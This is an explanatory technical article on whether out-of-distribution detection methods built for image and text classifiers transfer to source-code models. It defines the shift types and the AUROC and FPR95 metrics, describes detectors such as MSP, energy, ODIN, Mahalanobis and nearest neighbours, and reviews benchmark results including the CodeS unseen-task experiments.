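# Whether out-of-distribution detection methods developed for images and text transfer to source-code models

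## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what does a code model take as input?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier returns one of a fixed list of answers for any input, often with high confidence. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but a plain classifier will label it as some dish. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and warns when its answer may be worthless. The term dates from 2017, and most of the early work was on image classifiers, followed closely by text classifiers.

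Models that read program source code have the same weakness. Developers use them to look for security flaws, search code and complete half-written functions, and the code they receive keeps changing as new programmers, projects and library versions appear. Since 2021 a few studies have tried detectors from the image and text literature on these models, mostly small classifiers and pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn a program into a vector. Whether the detectors transfer depends a good deal on how one defines "unfamiliar program" and "transfer".

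### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. Yang and colleagues classify shifts by whether the distribution of inputs, P(X), or the distribution of correct labels, P(Y), changes. When P(Y) changes because classes appear that the model never learned, the vision literature calls this semantic shift, or more plainly "new-class shift". When only P(X) changes, so that the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, the usual term is covariate shift, or "same-class shift". *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates new-class shift with a vision system that encounters a bicycle for the first time, and same-class shift with one that encounters familiar objects at night.

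Programming contests supply a clean example in code. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CodeS*, trained classifiers to name the contest problem that a submitted program solves. Suppose that the training problems include adding up a list of numbers, and that none of them asks for the shortest path through a graph. A shortest-path program is then a case of new-class shift. No label on the classifier's list is correct, so its accuracy on such programs is zero by construction. For same-class shift, suppose that nearly all the training solutions to the summing problem look like this:

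```
total = 0
for v in values:
    total += v
print(total)
```

A new contestant submits `print(sum(values))`. The program looks different because it has no loop or running total, but its correct label is still one of the classifier's options, and the classifier may well predict it.

The model cannot classify the shortest-path program correctly, so it should abstain. Most users would want it to classify the one-line sum, and would find a warning a nuisance. Yang and colleagues consider detecting same-class shift a controversial goal, reasonable mainly in high-risk or privacy-sensitive settings where a model should answer only for inputs just like its training data. A detector that does not flag same-class shift has therefore not obviously failed, at least where the classifier still answers correctly.

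Security data fit the scheme less neatly. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-Based Out-of-distribution Source Code Data Identification*, count a function as OOD when its flaw belongs to a category of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses, that was absent from training. A security engineer would see that as a new class, but the underlying classifier outputs only "vulnerable" or "non-vulnerable", so it already has the correct label. Shifted data also keep a known label across the versions, projects and authors that Li, Chen and Yang (2021) compare in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*. They claim that this is generally true of program data, because programs share their keywords and differ only in the names that programmers invent, but the unseen contest problems of Hu and colleagues are a counterexample.

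### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector consists of a function that gives each input a score and a threshold that separates in-distribution (ID) inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yan, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines the score for code so that normal inputs receive high values and OOD inputs low ones. Methods that measure distance from the training data give OOD inputs the higher values, but negating the distance makes them follow the same convention. The simplest score is the probability that the classifier assigns to its top class. To set the threshold, practitioners usually take held-out ID data and choose the value that classifies 95% of it as ID. This step needs no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody can collect in advance everything that the training data leave out.

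AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two measures that recur in the experiments. It is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher familiarity score than a random OOD input. Suppose a detector gives three ID programs the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three OOD programs the scores 0.85, 0.3 and 0.2. The ID program at 0.9 scores higher than all three OOD programs, and the ID programs at 0.8 and 0.4 each score higher than two of them. Seven of the nine possible pairs are therefore in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 77.8%. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. A figure well below 50% means that the detector tends to give OOD inputs higher familiarity scores than ID inputs.

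AUROC averages over every possible threshold, whereas a deployed detector uses one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only three ID programs, accepting 95% means accepting all three, which puts the threshold at 0.4. At that threshold the detector also accepts one of the three OOD programs, the one at 0.85, so FPR95 is 33%.

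Some papers, such as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), swap the classes and treat OOD as positive. The threshold must then catch 95% of the OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. With the same detector and scores as in the example, the detector would have to flag everything up to 0.85, including the ID programs at 0.8 and 0.4, so FPR95 is 67%. Yan and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both count accepted OOD inputs instead, so their FPR95 figures are not directly comparable with those of the two outlier-exposure papers. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

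### One function in four forms

An image reaches a network as a grid of pixel values. A program can reach it in several forms, and the choice affects which differences the network can register. Take a short Python function:

```
def add(x, y):
    s = x + y
    return s
```

As a token sequence it is a list of 15 basic units, namely names, keywords, operators and punctuation (Python's own tokenizer adds markers for line ends and indentation):

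```
def  add  (  x  ,  y  )  :  s  =  x  +  y  return  s
```

A concrete syntax tree (CST) records how the grammar of the language groups those tokens. Tree-sitter's *Basic Parsing*, a page of documentation for a widely used parser, describes a tree with a node for every token, commas and parentheses included:

```
module
  function_definition
    def
    identifier: add
    parameters
      (
      identifier: x
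      ,
      identifier: y
      )
    :
    block
      expression_statement
        assignment
          identifier: s
          =
          binary_operator
            identifier: x
            +
            identifier: y
      return_statement
        return
        identifier: s
```

An abstract syntax tree (AST) keeps only the meaningful structure. Python's *ast* module gives roughly the following for the same function, with a few bookkeeping fields left out here:

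```
Module
  FunctionDef: add
    arguments: x, y
    Assign
      Name: s
      BinOp
        Name: x
        Add
        Name: y
    Return
      Name: s
```

The AST omits the brackets, commas and colon. It would also omit any comments and spacing, so one cannot reprint the original file from it. The documentation of LibCST, a Python parsing library, shows this with a one-line function call.

A data-flow graph drops the grammar and keeps the movement of values. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *GraphCodeBERT*, build it by parsing the code into an AST, taking the variables from the leaves as nodes, and drawing an edge to each variable from the variables that supply its value. If one numbers the variables of the example in order of appearance, the graph has six nodes and five edges:

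```
x1 → x4    y2 → y5    x4 → s3    y5 → s3    s3 → s6
```

Small edits to the function affect the four forms unequally.

| Edit | Token sequence | Syntax trees | Data-flow graph | Result of the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `s` to `result` | 2 of 15 tokens change | Same shape, two new labels | Same edges | Same |
| Replace the two-line body with `return x + y` | 12 tokens remain | The assignment disappears | Two edges remain | Same |
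| Change `+` to `-` | 1 of 15 tokens changes | Same shape, one new operator | Identical | Different |

The only edit that changes what the function computes produces the smallest change in every column and no change in the data-flow graph.

### The models that read them

Sequence networks take the tokens in order. Examples are the convolutional network in Hu and colleagues' experiments and VulDeePecker, a recurrent vulnerability detector that Nguyen and colleagues use as a baseline. Tree-based networks take the AST. The one in *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing* (2014) slides small subtree detectors over the whole tree, much as an image network slides filters over pixels, and then pools their outputs into a single vector.

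Graph networks for code take as input an AST with extra edges. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) links each token to the next, and each use of a variable to the places where the program last read or wrote it. The network then passes messages between neighbouring nodes for eight rounds, so information about a variable can travel between distant lines.

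Most of the recent studies use pretrained transformers, networks in which each token's vector depends on the vectors of the other tokens, weighted by a mechanism called attention. CodeBERT was trained on paired comments and code in six programming languages and takes a program as a plain sequence of tokens. GraphCodeBERT takes the comment, the code and the list of variables together as input, and one variable can attend to another only where the data-flow graph has an edge. The added structure modestly improved code search. Guo and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank (higher when the right result is nearer the top) of 0.713, against 0.693 for CodeBERT.

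In all these families, the network converts its input into an embedding (a vector at some layer), and a classifier converts the last embedding into class probabilities. Most detectors from the image literature use the embeddings or the probabilities rather than the pixels, so they can also run on a code model. But an unfamiliar program's embedding may still be close to those of familiar programs.

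### Why code might behave differently

Researchers have offered several hypotheses for why detection methods developed for images and text might transfer poorly to code models. They mostly argued from the nature of code, without running the same detector on comparable image, text and code models.

The most commonly cited difference between code and images is grammar. A photograph can shift by noise, blur or rotation, and an image benchmark can take its OOD examples from an unrelated collection, such as handwritten digits for a classifier of pets. Every valid program must obey the grammar of its language, and Li and colleagues infer that shifts in code are generally milder. Programs also share a common stock of keywords and operators, which Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, call the closed vocabulary, as opposed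 to the open vocabulary of names. They measured Java as more predictable than English, even after accounting for syntax, which suggests that programmers also choose to repeat themselves. If programs resemble one another this closely, an unfamiliar one may not stand out, but the same regularity could also make departures from it easier to notice.

*A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) reports that identifiers make up almost 70% of the characters in code, and that developers have to choose a name for each one, whereas prose writers mostly reuse existing words. A detector that reacts to new names would therefore raise false alarms on ordinary programs from a new project, even if their keywords and structure were similar to those in the training data.

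Readers can usually follow a sentence with a mistake in it, but swapping two arguments of a function can completely change what a program does. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi found a test in RavenDB, an open-source database, that checked the variable `clazz` where it should have checked `first`. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) note that a vulnerable function and its repaired version often differ by a few tokens, such as an added boundary check. They argue that surface syntax and project-specific names can obscure that difference in the embedding. Nguyen and colleagues make a related point about functions that share most of their harmless statements, and add that a single vulnerability label can cover many distinct patterns. If so, a detector could measure distance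 accurately and still miss a vulnerable program because it lies so close to a safe one.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

In the weakest sense, a detector transfers if it beats chance on code without modification. To test this, one trains an ordinary code classifier, applies the published scoring formula to it, and checks whether AUROC is reliably above 50%. A detector with an AUROC of 55% would pass this test but be of little use.

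Transfer can also mean that methods rank in the same order on code as on images and text. Practitioners would like to rely on this so that they can choose between scores without comparing them again on code. The ranking can change even when every method beats chance, and it can stay the same when all of them perform poorly.

Finally, a method may work once someone retrains the model for it. Nguyen and colleagues did this with three detectors from computer vision, keeping the principle of each but replacing the image network with one that encodes program statements. Success here shows that the idea carries over, though the new network or training data may explain part of the result. A fair test has to compare the retrained detector with a simple score on an equally well-trained model.

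## How do the detectors built for images and text work?

The detectors that researchers later tried on code all start from a trained classifier. From the last embedding h(x) of an input x, the classifier computes one raw output, or logit, per class. With K classes and logits f_1(x) to f_K(x), the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

```
p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + ... + exp(f_K(x))]
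```

Some detectors use the network as it is, and others retrain it so that familiar and unfamiliar inputs score further apart. As before, a higher score means a more familiar input, so some published formulas appear here with their signs reversed.

### Scores from the class outputs

Researchers call the top-class probability the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline for later work to beat:

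```
MSP(x) = max over c of p_c(x)
```

The maximum softmax probability detector uses only the classifier's ordinary output, without extra data or retraining. Hendrycks and Gimpel found in experiments that correctly classified inputs tend to receive a higher top probability than misclassified or OOD inputs. This ordering is enough for a detector, but they warned against treating the probability as a measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. Softmax uses exponentials, which turn modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so the probabilities are rarely nearly equal, even for meaningless inputs.

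Softmax also discards information. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose that a three-class network outputs the logits (8, 2, 1) for one program and (5, −1, −2) for another. The gaps between the logits are the same, so MSP is about 0.997 for both. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level:

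```
−E(x) = log[exp(f_1(x)) + ... + exp(f_K(x))]
```

For the two programs this gives about 8.003 and 5.003, so energy tells them apart. MSP does not, because its logarithm is the top logit minus the log-sum-exp, which is about −0.003 for both programs (8 − 8.003 and 5 − 5.003). Liu and colleagues show a similar pair from a real classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while their energy-based scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

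The standard classification loss does not directly reward low energy, which weakens Liu and colleagues' argument for using energy as a detector. They argue that ordinary training pushes down the energy of training inputs, so energy should follow the density of the training data. But the loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so it is the same for logits of (8, 2, 1) and (5, −1, −2) if the correct class is the same, even though the first set has lower energy. If familiar inputs end up with larger logits, that is a by-product of how networks train, and one would have to check it again for a code model.

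On CIFAR-10, energy scores had a lower average FPR95 than MSP across six outlier datasets (33.0% versus 51.0%), but their average AUROC was only slightly higher (91.9% versus 90.9%). On two of the six datasets, their AUROC was lower than MSP's.

ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the top probability as its score but changes how the network arrives at it:

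1. Divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. Call the resulting top probability S(x; T).
2. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to each pixel, and move each pixel by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises S.
3. Run the altered image through the network and use its top probability, again at temperature T, as the score.

```
x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to x)
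score(x) = S(x'; T)
```

At T = 1, a confident prediction's MSP depends almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, while at T = 1000 it depends on the average gap to all the other classes. For example, the logits (8, 2, 1) score higher than (8, 3, −12) at T = 1, with 0.997 against 0.993, but lower at T = 1000, with 0.3348 against 0.3361. Scores at such high temperatures lie close to 1/K, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that they may no longer be meaningful estimates of whether the prediction is correct. Temperature alone still cannot separate (8, 2, 1) from (5, −1, −2), because the divided logits also differ by a constant, which softmax cancels out.

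Liang and colleagues found that the nudge in step 2 can raise the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart. With T = 1000 and ε = 0.0012, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with cropped Tiny ImageNet images as the outliers. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each outlier dataset, using 1,000 held-out images from it. A deployed system has no such sample of the outliers it will encounter, but they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

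ODIN's nudge does not carry over directly to code, because a program's tokens are discrete. A pixel can become 0.0012 brighter, but if the network's vocabulary gives the name `total` the number 4,812, there is no token 4,812.0012, and token 4,813 may be an unrelated word. Someone adapting ODIN to code can leave out the nudge, which reduces the method to MSP with a temperature, or apply it to the vector that the network looks up for each token, where a gradient does exist. The nudged vector will usually not match any real token, and a step size that suits pixel brightness does not indicate what size would suit token vectors.

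### Scores from embeddings

An input can be far from all the training data and still fall well inside one class's region, in which case the classifier is confident and the class outputs give no warning. The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures distance in the embedding space instead. It requires the mean embedding μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how training embeddings spread around their own class means:

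```
μ_c  = mean of h(x) over training inputs of class c
Σ    = mean of (h(x) − μ_y)(h(x) − μ_y)ᵀ over all training inputs,
       where y is the class of x
M(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)
```

The inverse covariance in the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. For example, a class in a two-dimensional embedding might have its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16, so the second point gets a much higher out-of-distribution score.

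The method assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this with the known result that the best classifier has the softmax form under these conditions. But a softmax classifier can also work well on embeddings that are far from Gaussian, so its success doesn't establish the assumption. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning images to the nearest class mean by this distance was about as accurate as the original classifier. That is good evidence that the means and covariance capture the classes, but little evidence that each class is Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, later ran a normality test on image embeddings and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

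The published detector adds two steps to the last-layer Mahalanobis distance. It nudges the input as ODIN does, but in the direction that raises the Mahalanobis score. It also computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with the weights fitted on validation data. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on images of house numbers, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 93.9% for the plain last-layer distance, 98.3% with the nudge, 98.4% with several layers and 99.1% with both. ODIN reached 96.7% on the same test, better than the plain distance. A study that applies only the last-layer formula to code therefore tests a weaker detector than the published one.

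Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption. Their nearest-neighbour score works in four steps:

1. Compute the embedding of every training input and divide each embedding by its length, so that all have length one.
2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Sort the training embeddings by their ordinary distance from the new one.
4. Take the distance to the k-th closest, and put a minus sign in front of it.

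```
z(x)     = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖
score(x) = −‖z(x) − z_(k)‖,  where z_(k) is the k-th closest training embedding
```

If the three closest training embeddings are at distances 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, then k = 2 gives a score of −0.3. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. With k that large, one unusual training example near the new input cannot make the input look like training data. The score needs no class labels or matrix inversion, but the detector has to store and search the training embeddings.

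For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and five outlier datasets, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 29.2% for nearest neighbours, 37.9% for Mahalanobis, 38.0% for energy and 57.7% for MSP. The Mahalanobis results varied widely between datasets. The detector accepted 9.2% of house numbers and 83.5% of scene photographs from Places365, so two papers that each tested only one of these datasets would have drawn opposite conclusions.

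### Training the network for detection

A network that has only ever seen familiar data has had no reason to be unsure about anything else. Outlier exposure supplies one. The method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* continues the training of a finished classifier with two terms, the usual classification loss on familiar inputs and a second loss on a collection of example outliers:

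```
loss = mean over ID data of −log p_y(x)  +  λ · mean over outliers of H(x')
H(x') = −(1/K) · [log p_1(x') + ... + log p_K(x')]
```

H is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With three classes, an even spread gives H = log 3, about 1.10, while a confident prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives about 3.08. Training to reduce H on outliers therefore makes the network spread its probability more evenly on them, and MSP then serves as the detector.

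The outliers must be varied, but they need not come from the dataset used in the test. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* used a large collection of web images as outliers for small-image classifiers and sentences from Wikipedia for text classifiers. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 82.7% to 97.7% on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts sorted by topic. Images distorted with noise did not work as outliers because the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected other unfamiliar images no better than before. Corrupted programs, the obvious easy-to-make outliers for code, may fail for the same reason.

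Liu and colleagues use example outliers in a different way. Their loss leaves the probabilities on outliers alone and sets a target for the energy E, with one margin for each side:

```
loss = classification loss
     + λ · [ mean over ID data of   max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
           + mean over outliers of  max(0, m_out − E(x'))² ]
```

The margin loss penalizes familiar inputs whose energy is above m_in and outliers whose energy is below m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, a familiar input at −20 gets a penalty of 3² = 9 and an outlier at −10 gets 5² = 25. The loss creates a gap between the two groups only if m_in is below m_out, but the paper lists the candidate values for the two margins the other way round, apparently by mistake. With the same outliers and training settings, the margin loss had an FPR95 of 3.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, which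 has 100 classes, the figures were 47.6% and 58.1%.

Contrastive learning needs no outliers. It uses the known classes as stand-ins for the unknown, on the theory that a network which packs each class tightly will leave unfamiliar inputs in the empty space between. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, compared two such losses, each added to the ordinary classification loss while they fine-tuned a text model. The supervised contrastive loss compares each text in a batch with all the others. Using embeddings z of length one and a temperature τ, the loss for text i is

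```
L_i = −mean over same-class texts p of
       log[ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / sum over all other texts a of exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]
```

It falls when texts of the same class point in similar directions and texts of different classes do not. The margin loss of Zhou and colleagues works on squared distances between embeddings of any length:

```
same class:         ‖h_i − h_p‖²
different classes:  max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²)
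ξ = largest squared distance between two same-class texts in the batch
```

If the same-class pairs in a batch have squared distances of 1 and 4, the margin ξ is the larger value, 4. Two texts of different classes then add a penalty of 1 if their squared distance is 3, and no penalty if it is 10. Zhou and colleagues introduced this margin loss because the supervised contrastive loss hardly pushes classes further apart once they are fairly well separated. That explanation is incomplete, since the margin loss also stops pushing at ξ, but the margin loss gave better results.

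The methods ask for quite different things from a model:

| Detector | Needed from the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Class probabilities | None |
| Energy | Logits | None |
| ODIN | Logits and gradients with respect to the input | Data for choosing T and ε |
| Mahalanobis | Embeddings; gradients too if one keeps the nudge | Class labels of the training data |
| Nearest neighbours | Embeddings | Stored training embeddings |
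| Outlier exposure | Class probabilities | Example outliers, further training |
| Energy margin loss | Logits | Example outliers, further training |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | Embeddings | Class labels, further training |

MSP, energy and ODIN don't work on a code encoder without a classifier on top, but nearest neighbours would. A model available only through an online service may return just probabilities, which are enough for MSP but not for the other methods.

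### How they compare on images

Each of the original papers reports that its method beat earlier ones, usually on outlier datasets the researchers chose themselves. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reran about 40 methods under common rules. They tuned settings on validation outliers whose classes do not appear in the test, and removed test images that overlapped with the familiar classes. They also left out some resized pictures that Liang and colleagues had used, because resizing artefacts made them easy to spot.

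The benchmark separates near-OOD from far-OOD data. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains other object photographs, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier datasets by how hard they were for detectors to identify. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with near-OOD before far-OOD. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K have 200 and 1,000 classes.

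| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 84.8 / 89.0 | not tested |

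No method is best on all of these benchmarks. Among the detectors that need no outliers, nearest neighbours has the highest score in the table on CIFAR-10, but it is about five points behind MSP on the near-OOD part of ImageNet-1K. Mahalanobis falls almost to chance there, while relative Mahalanobis, a variant that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, reaches 77.0%. Outlier exposure has the highest near-OOD score wherever Zhang and colleagues tested it, but it is behind MSP on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200. They conclude that example outliers help mainly when they resemble the test outliers.

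The performance of later methods also depends on the dataset and the network. ASH, which prunes a network's internal activations before scoring, reached 95.7% on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K but only 78.5% for CIFAR-10. The best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K was 82.2%, from ASH on a network trained with artificially altered images. ASH lost much of its advantage when Zhang and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, whereas relative Mahalanobis suited transformers better. Most recent code models are transformers, so a ranking from convolutional image networks is a poor guide to them, even apart from the differences between images and code.

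These figures all concern new-class shift. Zhang and colleagues also tested same-class shift by adding blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of known objects to the familiar images, which a good detector should accept. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points, and MSP's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Image detectors thus already tend to confuse unusual pictures of known objects, such as dogs, with pictures of something new.

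Small differences in such tables deserve little weight because a finite test set can make both AUROC and FPR95 look better than they are (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*).

### How they compare on text

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct text counterpart. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained text transformer, separately on each of four classification datasets. Two contain film reviews, one contains questions, and the fourth is 20 Newsgroups. The outliers came from datasets for other tasks. The table gives average AUROC in per cent. The cosine score is an input's highest cosine similarity to any text in a familiar validation set, so it ranks inputs in the same order as a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1.

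| Score | Ordinary fine-tuning | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.1 | 90.4 | 93.0 |
| Energy | 94.0 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.5 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Cosine | 98.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 |

The choice of score mattered more than the contrastive training. Switching from MSP to Mahalanobis raised AUROC by over four points without changing the model, and training with the margin loss then added one more. The effect of the margin loss is clearer in FPR95, which fell from 7.3% to 1.7%. The margin loss helped more with a smaller encoder, BERT-base, where it raised Mahalanobis AUROC from 95.7% to 98.4%.

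The image and text results differ on two points, so they don't give a single ranking of detectors to apply to code models. Mahalanobis is the best score on RoBERTa but the worst in the ImageNet table. The supervised contrastive loss made detection slightly worse for RoBERTa, but Sun and colleagues found that it reduced the FPR95 of nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 from 29.2% to 11.1%. This may be because they trained an image network from scratch with that loss, while Zhou and colleagues added it when fine-tuning a model that already had good embeddings.

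The near-perfect text figures also depend on how the outliers are chosen. Outliers from another dataset differ in length, style and subject as well as in class. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, removing one class from a dataset, training on the rest and using the removed class as the outliers. AUROC for Mahalanobis with the margin loss dropped to 76.6% on the question dataset and 78.5% on 20 Newsgroups, and no method reached 80% on either. Five years earlier, Hendrycks and Gimpel had obtained 75% on 20 Newsgroups using MSP with a simple linear classifier and five topics held out. The set-ups differ, but a far better language model and a more elaborate detector seem to have improved the result very little. Some held-out classes are easier to detect, and Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 92% and 95% on two collections of Reuters news stories.

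A fair standard for code detectors therefore depends on where the unfamiliar programs come from. A detector that scores 80% on programs from the same source as the training data, but with an unseen label, does about as well as text detectors on discussion posts. That score would be poor if the programs came from a different collection.

More recent text work has moved from topic classifiers to chatbot safety. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) treat harmful prompts as OOD and model only the safe ones. In one comparison they embedded 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts and measured each one's distance from the centre of the safe texts. Mahalanobis distance again did better, with an AUROC of 94.4% against 73.3% for ordinary distance. Their full method, which combines neighbourhood statistics from three text encoders, reached 99.6% on a benchmark labelled "code", but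 that benchmark contains policy-violating prompts from a coding setting, so the result does not measure detection of unfamiliar programs. The safe and harmful texts in their benchmarks also come from different datasets, so a detector may be responding partly to the source.

Ganguly and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning a model for a task can make its embeddings less useful for detection. Citing earlier work, they say that a pretrained model keeps each domain in one clean cluster, and that fine-tuning splits the cluster, leaving gaps where outliers can go undetected. If that holds for code, a detector could work better on a pretrained encoder than on a fine-tuned one. But fine-tuning does not always do this damage, since Mahalanobis reached 98.5% in the RoBERTa results after ordinary fine-tuning.

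## Which image detectors recognise programs that solve an unseen task?

A program that solves a task the classifier never learned is the clearest case of new-class shift in code. Hu and colleagues used their CodeS benchmark (preprint 2022, shorter version published 2023) to test four published detectors on such programs. The programs are contest submissions, and each contest task is one class. CodeS also has splits by programmer, date, tokens and syntax tree, in which the tasks stay the same.

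### The unseen-task test

Hu and colleagues collected one dataset, Python75, from the contest site AtCoder. They kept 75 tasks from 25 contests, each with at least 1,000 accepted Python solutions. The other two datasets, Java250-S and Python800-S, come from Project CodeNet, a large collection of contest programs released by IBM.

In each dataset, they set aside a random group of tasks, trained a classifier on the rest, and tested it on new solutions to tasks from both groups. In one of their examples, the known task is to work out a hotel bill when the nightly price changes after a few nights, and the unseen task is to count the multiples of one number between two others. Both programs read a few integers, do some arithmetic and print a result. The known and unseen tasks come from the same collection, so a detector can't use differences in the programs' origins to tell them apart.

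| Dataset | Known tasks | Unseen tasks | Training programs | Test programs (known / unseen) | Accuracy on known tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python75 | 65 | 10 | 54,990 | 10,010 / 10,000 | 97.0% |
| Java250-S | 200 | 50 | 45,000 | 15,000 / 15,000 | 87.9% |
| Python800-S | 640 | 160 | 144,000 | 48,000 / 48,000 | 82.5% |

The classifier is a small convolutional network that reads each program as a sequence of tokens. Hu and colleagues ran MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on it, and for outlier exposure they trained a second network with the same architecture.

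As a control, they also split the solutions to every task at random and called one part in-distribution (ID) and the other out-of-distribution (OOD). The two parts do not differ systematically, so a sound detector should have an AUROC close to 50%. The familiar test programs also served as validation data during training, which could have made the network a little more confident on them. The control also tests for this effect. MSP was within 0.4 points of 50% on all three random splits, so any such effect was negligible.

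The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the random split before the unseen tasks.

| Detector | Python75 | Java250-S | Python800-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.2 / 91.3 | 50.1 / 81.0 | 49.7 / 78.9 |
| ODIN | 62.8 / 61.4 | 49.7 / 44.9 | 37.6 / 13.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.1 / 70.5 | 52.3 / 70.8 | 48.6 / 53.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 49.6 / 61.1 | 48.1 / 52.7 | 50.0 / 50.5 |

### MSP works about as well as on images

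MSP, the oldest and simplest of the four, clearly did best. Hu and colleagues infer from these results that programs are harder to tell apart than images or texts. But they did not run an image or text classifier for comparison, and the published image figures do not support their inference. In Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD image tests, MSP's score fell from 88.0% with 10 known classes to 76.0% with 1,000. On code it fell from 91.3% with 65 known classes to 78.9% with 640. The networks and data differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is no sign that code is especially difficult. Text classifiers did no better in Zhou and colleagues' held-out-class test.

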